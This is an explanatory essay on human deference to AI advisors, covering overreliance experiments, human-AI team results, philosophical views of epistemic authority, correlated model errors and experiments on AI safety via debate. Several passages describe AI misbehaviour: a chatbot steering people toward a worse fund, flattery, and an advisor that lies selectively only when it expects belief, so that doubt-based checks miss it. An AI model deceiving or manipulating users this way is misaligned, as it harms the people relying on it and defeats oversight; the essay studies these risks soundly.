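Under these rules, it pays to answer only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. The paid group with access to AI answered 98% of the questions and got 17% right, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. Those without it lost about 8 cents.

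Payment helped somewhat, in that people asked the AI system for advice less often and got more answers right. In a further experiment, where participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, payment raised the share of "don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among those who could ask the AI system. But under the same rules, those who couldn't ask it answered "don't know" 41% of the time. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not anyone had asked for it, as AI summaries now do above many search results. People again rarely answered "don't know", doing so 1% of the time without pay and 7% with it.

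Marcoccia and her colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has a fair reason to believe what an AI system tells him about a uniform, and he couldn't tell from the answer "red" that it was wrong. The experiments also can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, since they were given hardly any good advice. When advice is usually correct, it might be no bad thing for "don't know" answers to disappear, but as the researchers acknowledge, nobody has tested whether they would disappear to the same degree.

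The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. In the unpaid groups across the experiments, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some of those with AI must have known the right answer, or could have guessed it, but followed the AI's wrong advice instead. The paid groups saw the same advice and did better, so at least some people had knowledge they didn't use unless they were paid. Others may have looked up the answers, but the researchers did not record this.

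These people followed advice much more closely than those who moved only a third of the way towards an advisor. The method may explain part of the difference. In the standard experiment, people must give an estimate before they see any advice, and they can then compromise between two numbers. Someone who asks a chatbot straight away may never form an opinion to weigh against its advice, and some choices, such as between two hairstyles, have no midpoint. If this explanation is right, it would help to write down an answer before asking, though none of these experiments tested that.

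### Advice from a system with something to sell

The film questions gave people little they could check, but participants in an experiment from August 2026 could have worked out the answer themselves. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes how they chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was always better. That fund cost less overall however much a person contributed, and participants earned more if they chose well, according to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026).

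Some people chose between two funds alone, while others had advice from a chatbot or a human adviser. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive to persuade, also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

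The researchers told some participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice, but it influenced them as much as it did the others. This is discouraging for source vigilance, because people in the credit card experiments had discounted advice quite sensibly when they knew about the advisor's bonus. Those experiments asked people to judge the advice with the bonus in plain view. Here, participants were choosing a fund while a chatbot answered their questions, and the bank's interest may have been easy to forget or to dismiss as harmless.

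### Do people and AI systems do better together?

Many safeguards rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Oversight improves the final decision only if people override the system mostly when it is wrong.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on how people and AI systems perform together. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI system, but adding a person to a better AI system tended to make the results worse.

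In one experiment, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the AI system 73%. Together they reached 69%, less than the system alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on the machine. The people sorting birds could see some of the system's mistakes. Those reading hotel reviews had little basis for disagreeing with it, so many of their corrections must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

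This matters for advice from a far more capable system, which by definition falls into the group where people tended to make things worse. But results varied widely around the average, and the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most people had much practice with chatbots. In most of them, people chose between set answers. In the few where they created something, such as a piece of writing, people and machines together tended to do better than either alone.

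In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 90%. The doctors who had it could have scored much higher by adopting its answers, but evidently they either didn't get those answers from it or didn't believe them, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to uncritical acceptance.

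Patients may fail to pick out good advice from a language model even when they receive it. Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in 2025 on nearly 1,300 members of the British public who read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave language models the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, which was no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some left out important symptoms when they wrote to the model. In many other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but the person didn't include it in their answer.

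The models in both trials are now old, and better ones may prompt users for the missing symptoms or give clearer explanations. That would improve the advice without making people better at judging it.

Relying on a machine may also weaken the judgement that people need to check it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres, which introduced software that highlights possible growths on a screen while the doctor works. Before the software was introduced, doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28% of patients. After several months of using it for some patients, they found them in 22% of those they examined without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. If the software was responsible, the doctors became worse at spotting growths themselves, a skill they need to notice any that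 the software misses.

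## Whether to defer to a better judge

If the doctors in Goh's trial had known how well GPT-4 would do alone, they would have had a good reason to copy its answers, including the ones that looked wrong to them. Philosophers have debated for decades whether people should rely on experts in this way. The arguments for deferring get stronger as the advisor gets better, but so do some of the objections.

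### The case for deferring

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could look into any one of them, but not into all of them. His argument for relying on experts has roughly four steps:

1. People believe far more than they could ever check.
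2. They can have good reasons to think that an expert has investigated a claim, even if they couldn't understand what she found.
3. On her own subject, she is more likely to be right than they are.
4. If they put their own judgement in place of hers, they will therefore be wrong more often.

In "Epistemic Dependence", John Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layman can still raise objections, but the expert has to decide whether they are any good. The layman may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to him.

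Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more. Nobody could have done all this work alone, and many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

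The hardest step is establishing that the expert is the better judge. Hardwig admits that a patient who suspects his doctor of incompetence would generally need a doctor's knowledge to find out. The patient can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on them. Hardwig answers that even a lesser expert will do better than a layman. An AI system's track record can sometimes make it easier to establish that the system is the better judge.

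Hardwig says a layman may refuse to defer if he thinks the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments and will eventually catch a colleague who cheats. If that is right, honesty matters most in an advisor whose reasoning nobody can follow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. But the principle is about what the system believes, and people would have only what it told them. They would need to know that it was honest, which its intelligence doesn't establish. In the same book, Bostrom discusses how such a system might hide aims that conflict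 with ours.

### Replacing your own reasons

You can defer to an expert by giving her opinion a great deal of weight while still giving some weight to your own reasons. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) defends a stricter view called preemption, on which the authority's opinion replaces your own reasons. Suppose you think you should turn left, but your satnav directs you right. If you treat it as an authority, your hunch no longer counts, so you don't weigh it against the satnav's direction. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the 2012 book in which Zagzebski set out the view, mentions a companion condition. If the satnav had directed you left, you would have had just as much reason to turn left as you now have to turn right.

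Zagzebski takes her main argument from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone getting advice from a better investor on whether to sell shares. If this person follows the investor's advice except when he feels strongly that she is wrong, he will replace some of her decisions with worse ones of his own, and his record will fall below hers.

Arnon Keren accepts preemption but objects to this argument for it. An investor has to sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement, which might be better in some disagreements. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that people should do the same when the authority does. That is a good reply if the advisor admits to being unsure, but it would not have helped the people in the film experiments, whose AI system gave an answer nearly every time even though it was almost always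 wrong.

In *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), Thomas Grundmann argues that laypeople should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject. He thinks that the ideal of thinking critically for oneself helps conspiracy theories to spread. In his view, some people judge more reliably than others because they have more evidence or reason better from it. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) criticises this picture of expertise, pointing out that groups without credentials, such as the AIDS activists of ACT-UP, have successfully challenged experts on highly technical questions, though it took a lot of organisation and hard work. This objection is weaker if the advisor is a machine that nobody could match by studying harder. But patients also know things about their own lives that their doctors don't, and a cleverer advisor may lack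 the same information.

Jennifer Lackey has raised a more basic problem with preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace all your own reasons. If it does, you have no way to notice when the authority says something absurd. Suppose a doctor you trust tells you to drink bleach. Your own knowledge of bleach should stop you, but preemption would require you to set that knowledge aside.

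Defenders reply that preemption sets aside your reasons about the subject but not your reasons to doubt the source. If the doctor recommends bleach, you can conclude that she isn't reliable. But you can conclude this only by using what you know about bleach, which is one of the reasons preemption was supposed to set aside. Hexsel partially defends preemption. On his version, people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and he argues that this doesn't leave them vulnerable to authorities who exploit their trust. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey rejects both replacing your own reasons with the authority's view and adding that view to them as a general policy.

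### What your own opinion still adds

The main rival to preemption is the total evidence view, on which an authority's word is one piece of evidence, often a very strong one, to combine with whatever else you know. The two views differ less in practice than they seem to.

The listener in the earlier example gets 70% of two-choice questions right and the advisor gets 95%, with independent mistakes. If he weighs both opinions properly, he will always follow the advisor, because his own opinion is never strong enough to outweigh hers. He therefore gives the same answers as someone who ignores his own opinion. But he can be about 98% sure when he and the advisor agree and only 89% sure when they don't, while the person who ignores his own opinion is 95% sure of every answer. If each has time to check one answer in ten, only the listener who weighs both opinions can pick out the answers more likely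 to be wrong, which are the ones where he and the advisor disagreed.

Raz's argument therefore gives the listener a good reason to do what the better judge says, but not to forget that he disagreed. Christoph Jäger also objects to preemption in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), but his objection concerns people who already agree with the authority. Under preemption, they would have to discard the reasons that led them to the right answer.

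People who follow the total evidence view risk counting the same evidence twice. If a person and their advisor both rely on the same newspaper article, their agreement isn't additional evidence. People often can't tell how much of their evidence an advisor has already considered. If the advisor is a system that has read most of what they have read, they should probably assume it has considered anything they learned from a book.

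### When to overrule and when to check

How much your doubts are worth depends on how good the advisor is. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, and either mistake would be equally bad. The advisor is wrong with probability *e*. You feel doubtful about a fraction *s* of its wrong answers and a fraction *f* of its right ones. If you feel doubtful about an answer, the chance that it is wrong is

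*es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

It makes sense to overrule the advisor only if this chance is more than half, which means that *es* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives

*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The left side measures how much more often you doubt wrong answers than right ones. The table shows how large it has to be, and what a listener who doubts 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones could learn from their doubt.

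| Advisor's error rate | *s*/*f* needed to overrule | Chance that a doubted answer is wrong | Chance that an undoubted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 56% | 18% |
| 10% | 9 | 25% | 5% |
| 5% | 19 | 14% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 3% | 0.5% |

This listener's ratio is 3, so he should overrule the worst of these advisors when he doubts it, but none of the others. Few people would reach a ratio of 19. Even the participants in the puzzle experiments who received pay and feedback rejected wrong answers only about five times as often as right ones. At that ratio, overruling an advisor would make sense only if it was wrong more than about 16% of the time.

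His doubts are still informative. In every row, an answer he doubts is several times as likely to be wrong as one he doesn't, so he can check the answers he doubts instead of reversing them. Suppose the advisor is wrong 5% of the time and a check always reveals the right answer.

| What he does with 1,000 answers | Mistakes that remain | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 50 | 0 |
| Reverses the ones he doubts | 210 | 0 |
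| Checks the ones he doubts | 20 | 220 |
| Checks them all | 0 | 1,000 |

Reversing the answers he doubts leaves him with four times as many mistakes as accepting everything, because he corrects 30 wrong answers but makes 190 right ones wrong. Checking the answers he doubts removes more than half of the advisor's mistakes. If a mistake costs $1,000, he should pay up to $136 to check an answer he doubts and up to $26 to check one he doesn't. If the advisor is wrong 1% of the time, those limits fall to $29 and $5.

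Suppose he takes his doubt to a specialist whose mistakes are independent of the advisor's and of his own, and she disagrees with the advisor. The advisor's answer still had an 86% chance of being right before she disagreed, so he should side with her only if she gets more than about 86% of such questions right. If she gets 80% right, the advisor is still more likely to be correct, but the chance that it is wrong rises to 39%, which gives him a better reason to check further.

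The rule for when to overrule an advisor changes if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the advisor identifies a wild mushroom as edible, the listener has doubts, and there is only a 14% chance that the advisor is wrong. The listener should still refuse to eat it, because refusing is the better choice whenever wrongly eating the mushroom would be more than about six times as bad as wrongly throwing it away. Keren's option of suspending judgement is often similar, since declining to act on an answer may do little harm.

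Overruling an advisor is harder to justify when a question has more than two possible answers. If the advisor is wrong about a yes-or-no question, the other answer must be right. But if it is wrong about which of 50 diseases a patient has, the patient's own guess will probably be wrong too.

### When the average error rate misleads

These calculations use the advisor's error rate on the question at hand, which may be very different from its overall rate. Suppose an advisor gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, including five of the ten that are emergencies. Someone who knows only the overall rate will think an answer he doubts has a 14% chance of being wrong, and will follow it. In an emergency, the chance is actually 75%, and he should overrule it. If the advisor's mistakes are concentrated in the questions where most is at stake, he can lose far more by deferring than he would expect from the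 overall rate.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adapts the total evidence view to machines by making deference the default and listing four exceptions. Users should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if:

- the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees;
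- the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The last exception can justify overruling even an excellent advisor. Suppose your satnav, which is wrong about one route in 1,000, directs you over a bridge that you can see has collapsed. You would almost never see this on a good route, so *s*/*f* is enormous and you should stop. Most private doubts are much weaker. People also tend to assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered their reasons. Lange thinks this makes them defer more uncritically to AI than to a human expert.

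He suggests that users give the system the missing information and ask it to reconsider. This is sensible, but it would be safer to ask the question again in a new conversation with the missing information included, because of the risk of flattery.

An advisor with its own aims is a worse problem because it can choose which errors to make. Suppose it lies in 5% of its answers, but only when it expects the listener to believe it, so he doubts only 5% of the lies. He still doubts 20% of the true answers. An answer he doubts now has about a 1% chance of being false, compared with about 6% for one he doesn't doubt. If he checks every answer he doubts, he will make about 190 checks per 1,000 answers and catch two or three lies. The same number of random checks would catch nine or ten.

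This is awkward for the otherwise attractive account in *Caveat Usor* of how trust and vigilance fit together. The paper describes trust in an AI system as an attitude of not questioning its answers, and vigilance as a readiness to suspend that attitude when signs of malfunction appear. On this account, vigilance doesn't include actively looking for such signs, because that would be incompatible with trust. This kind of vigilance is enough if a system's mistakes tend to look like mistakes. But if the system may be hiding something, people would also have to check some answers that look good. If it told only one important lie, even random checks would probably miss it.

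### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that people could owe this sort of deference to AI systems. Andrea Ferrario and two colleagues argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, and that a system can make very accurate predictions without either. On their view, a person who successfully uses such a system can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be an expert and an authority.

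AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which makes it harder to deny that they have any intellectual abilities. The idea of the hybrid has a different problem, which is that adding a person to a system that was already better than the person tended to make the results worse in the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues reviewed. Specialists who can simplify and strengthen a machine's proof are a much better example of a successful hybrid than a patient with a chatbot.

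Rico Hauswald proposes redefining an authority as anything whose indications of the truth are strong enough that you should believe them. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. Bell suggests keeping the existing definition and treating AI systems as if they were human informants whenever the differences don't affect the question. For example, people could choose between two AI systems by comparing their biases and track records, as Goldman proposed for human experts. This is a useful starting point, but a machine's record on one kind of question predicts its performance on another less reliably than a person's does.

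If someone only wants to know whether to follow an answer, accuracy usually matters most, but understanding matters when the case is unusual. A doctor who knows why a drug works may realise that it would harm a patient unlike any she has treated. If a system is accurate only because new cases resemble the ones it learned from, its error rate on ordinary patients is weak evidence of how well it would judge that patient's case.

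Hardwig also assumed that a chain of trust ends with a person who has the evidence. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, points out that scientists now use AI applications whose calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow completely. If such a system predicts that a molecule will kill a bacterium, nobody may know why. Scientists can still test the molecule in a dish and rely on the result in place of the missing reasons. If no such test exists, the chain ends with the AI system rather than a person who has the evidence.

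Many people already treat chatbots as authorities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts chatbots with calculators, maps and clocks, which people use without regarding them as experts. It argues that people who can read a model's reasoning are more inclined to see the model as humanlike and superior to themselves, and so to defer to it. Lange complained that many systems give no reasons, but a system that does give reasons may lead people to defer to it on the wrong grounds.

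### What deference costs

Someone who always defers may get more answers right but understand less, and he needs some understanding to know which answers to doubt. Suppose that after years of deferring, he doubts 40% of wrong answers instead of 60%, and still doubts 20% of right ones. If his advisor is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that an answer he doubts is wrong falls from 14% to less than 10%, so his doubts are less useful for deciding what to check. Lange argues that his own approach would slow this decline because users have to stay alert for the four exceptions. That is plausible, but the doctors in the colonoscopy study were presumably also supposed to stay alert.

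Zagzebski thinks that people can take moral beliefs on authority, as they can other beliefs, but that they can't get moral understanding from testimony, although other people can help them towards it. Suppose an advisor tells you, correctly, that you ought to break a promise to a friend. You might break it and still be unable to explain to her why it was right, or to tell whether you should break the next one. Baril suggests that working out such matters for yourself may be an important part of living well. If so, a correct answer from someone else wouldn't give you everything you wanted.

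The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes practical questions, where we want correct information and can defer to get it, from questions of value, where we want to understand the answer first-hand. Kallestrup and Cavasin, in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, call this too simple, because the difference between first-hand and second-hand knowledge doesn't line up with the difference between practical questions and questions of value. For instance, an engineer may want to understand why a bridge will stand, not just be told that it will.

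The case for deference is also weaker on moral questions, even for someone who cares only about getting the right answer. Deference makes sense only if the advisor is the better judge, and people can't measure an advisor's error rate where they have no agreed answers to check against. A system may reason about ethics more carefully than its users and know far more philosophy, which is some evidence that it judges better. But two people can reason carefully from different values and reach opposite conclusions, so a user who disagrees with the system may have no way to tell whether it understands the question better or just has different values.

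Many difficult decisions combine both kinds of question. A woman whose father is too ill to speak may have to decide whether he should have a risky operation. If an AI system predicts survival more accurately than his surgeons do, she has good reason to accept its figure. She also has to judge whether he would want to live with the disabilities that might follow. For that she can draw on what she has learned from knowing him for forty years, most of which she could never convey to the system.

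## Setting advisors against one another

Suppose the woman whose father is ill asks three AI systems whether his scan shows a tumour, and all three say yes. Before asking, she thought the odds of a tumour were even, and each system reads 90% of such scans correctly, whether or not there is a tumour. If their mistakes are independent, each yes multiplies the odds of a tumour by nine, so the odds become 729 to 1. If the second and third systems copied the first, the odds are only 9 to 1, the same as if she had asked one system.

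Goldman lists agreement among experts as evidence that a novice can use, but its value depends on how the experts came to agree. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so a novice should expect the systems to share some mistakes.

### How often AI systems make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Someone who consults the two best systems available may therefore get a less independent second opinion than someone who consults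 two mediocre ones.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered questions about Colombian law wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a user couldn't tell which one.

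Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' shared mistakes may be defensible readings.

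A standard formula shows how much the overlap costs. If the mistakes of *k* advisors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the advisors are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The average correlation among Kohli's judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same overlap could never make the panel worth more than 2.6.

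Even this formula can be too optimistic, because it compares advisors only in pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. Based on the overlaps between pairs of models, Chen would have expected seven or eight such problems. The numbers are small, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. But if the result holds up, advisors all fail on the same question more often than pairwise comparisons suggest, and voting can't help on those questions.

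Shared mistakes may be a bigger problem in forecasting, where people can't check the answer for months or years. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Other research has typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

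Choosing systems from different companies only partly prevents them from making the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used readings of models' internal activity to compare how pairs of models judged the same claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family.

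We can see why the difference is so small by calculating how often both advisors are wrong. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to two systems that each read 90% of scans correctly and give the same answer.

| Correlation between mistakes | Chance that both are wrong | Odds that their shared answer is right |
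|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81 to 1 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 25 to 1 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 20 to 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 9 to 1 |

A second opinion is still worth having at 25 to 1, but getting it from a different family of models improves the odds much less than full independence would.

Users can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the answer. They can ask each system whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, in a separate conversation, whether 61 is larger than 72. A system that answers yes both times must be wrong once. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that these checks caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the rest, both systems were consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

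### Advisors who want opposite things

Rivalry between two advisors can't bring out a fact that neither knows. But if one keeps quiet about an inconvenient fact, a rival who also knows it may be glad to bring it up. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed such situations in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, advisors can leave facts out but can't invent them, because the listener can check anything they reveal.

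A shrewd enough listener needs only one advisor. Suppose a house has a survey grade from 1 to 10, which the seller can show or hide. If the seller hides it, a suspicious buyer assumes it is a 1, so any seller with a higher grade will show it. This works only because the buyer knows that the survey exists and what the seller wants.

Competition between advisors can bring out facts that the listener doesn't know to ask for. When a drug company's researcher reports only the patients who improved, a rival company's researcher who has seen the same results will mention those who didn't. Even a listener who takes each fact at face value and never wonders what is missing can then make the choice he would have made if he had known everything.

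The result depends on demanding conditions. Whenever the listener is about to choose wrongly, at least one advisor must prefer the right choice and be able to prove the facts that support it. Two surgeons who offer rival operations are competitors, but neither gains by telling a patient that most people recover without surgery. Once the listener has all the facts, he must also understand them and draw the right conclusion. That may be too much to expect when the advisors are far more capable than he is.

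### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to create opposed interests deliberately. It has four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains whatever the loser loses.

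Debate is primarily a way to train AI systems. If honest answers win debates, the systems should learn to give them from the start, so users wouldn't need to watch a debate for each question.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until it reaches a point he can settle. He doesn't have to think of the points himself or hear every argument for each place.

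Setting two advisors against each other can let a judge settle questions far beyond his own abilities. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and Bob disputes her count. The right answer is about 37.6 billion, far too many for the judge to count. But he can ask Alice for the number in each half of the range and check that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

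Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result for debaters who play perfectly. Whether it holds with real people and AI systems depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they said only experiments could test. In a first test, a simple program had to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the program was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters argued for different digits and took turns choosing pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, much like the advisors in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

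### Early experiments and the hidden text

To test debate with words, researchers needed debaters who knew more than the judge, so several teams used questions about long passages of text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer such questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Julian Michael and others let the debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which one advisor argues for one answer, right or wrong. Akbir Khan's team reported in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges in this setting, and helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

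When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 without hiding a text from them, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this history as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. Quoting the decisive sentence helps a judge who hasn't seen it, but a person advised by a much smarter system may have every document and still not understand what follows from them.

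### Human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people and hid no text from them. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement paired with it was that the government had funded exploratory research into such flights and then abandoned them as unworkable.

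Participants chose the statement they believed and said how confident they were. In the main debate experiment, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy argued for a different statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one of the statements, and participants could ask it questions.

The share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The two groups started at different levels, so it is fairer to compare people who began wrong separately from those who began right.

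| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The lone advisor changed more minds than debate did, but about equally toward right and wrong answers. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after they consulted the lone advisor, and from 58 to 68 after debate. Someone who consults one persuasive system may therefore become more confident in an answer that is no more likely to be right.

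The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was only 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. People who began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. In another experiment, people who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

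Combining several people's judgements gave better results. After the experiments, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and gave more weight to the more confident members' votes. The groups' accuracy was 45.8% before the debates and 65.3% after them. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, so the weighting changed the outcome for only about two groups. The groups' answers came from three of the experiments, including the main one, so they aren't separate confirmation that debate works. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made them more confident but no more accurate.

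Participants would have done much better by asking an AI system directly. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. If people know that a system is honest and accurate, deferring to it works better than judging a debate. Debate is for cases where they don't know this, and in those cases its advantage over consultancy matters more than the final accuracy it produces.

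An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about it. The advisors were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

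Debate helped sceptical and mainstream participants about equally. Consultancy made mainstream participants less accurate, mainly because the consultant talked them out of correct answers. When the consultant contradicted a participant's first answer, participants of both kinds accepted 75% of its correct answers and 51% of its wrong ones. They could therefore partly tell good advice from bad without a second advisor, but they still gave up half of their correct answers when the consultant argued against them.

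In both experiments, people did better with two opposed advisors than with one, although the experiments used different models, topics and participants. People improved more in the newer study, where they started from a lower level, but they ended at a higher level in the COVID-19 study, where they could question the debaters. Neither study tested questions that require long reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no experts in the relevant fields had checked their statements.

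### AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI systems to judge debates between stronger ones. In the 2026 study, this worked poorly for some judges. Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance, and GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%.

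To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start from a true or false view of the topic. Two of the five leading models they tested then improved significantly, GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. Expanding a panel from three AI judges to seven did not reliably help. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, discussion tended to spread the majority's view, right or wrong. Discussion helped only in panels that combined different models and personas, and the improvement was significant only in panels of seven.

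Elasky and colleagues found a more useful pattern in May 2026, though they tested only five pairings of strong and weak models. In their version of debate, one strong model solves a programming or logic problem and a second says whether it agrees and why. The weaker model judges the solution after seeing the full problem, the solution and the criticism. Adding the critic significantly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in the other two.

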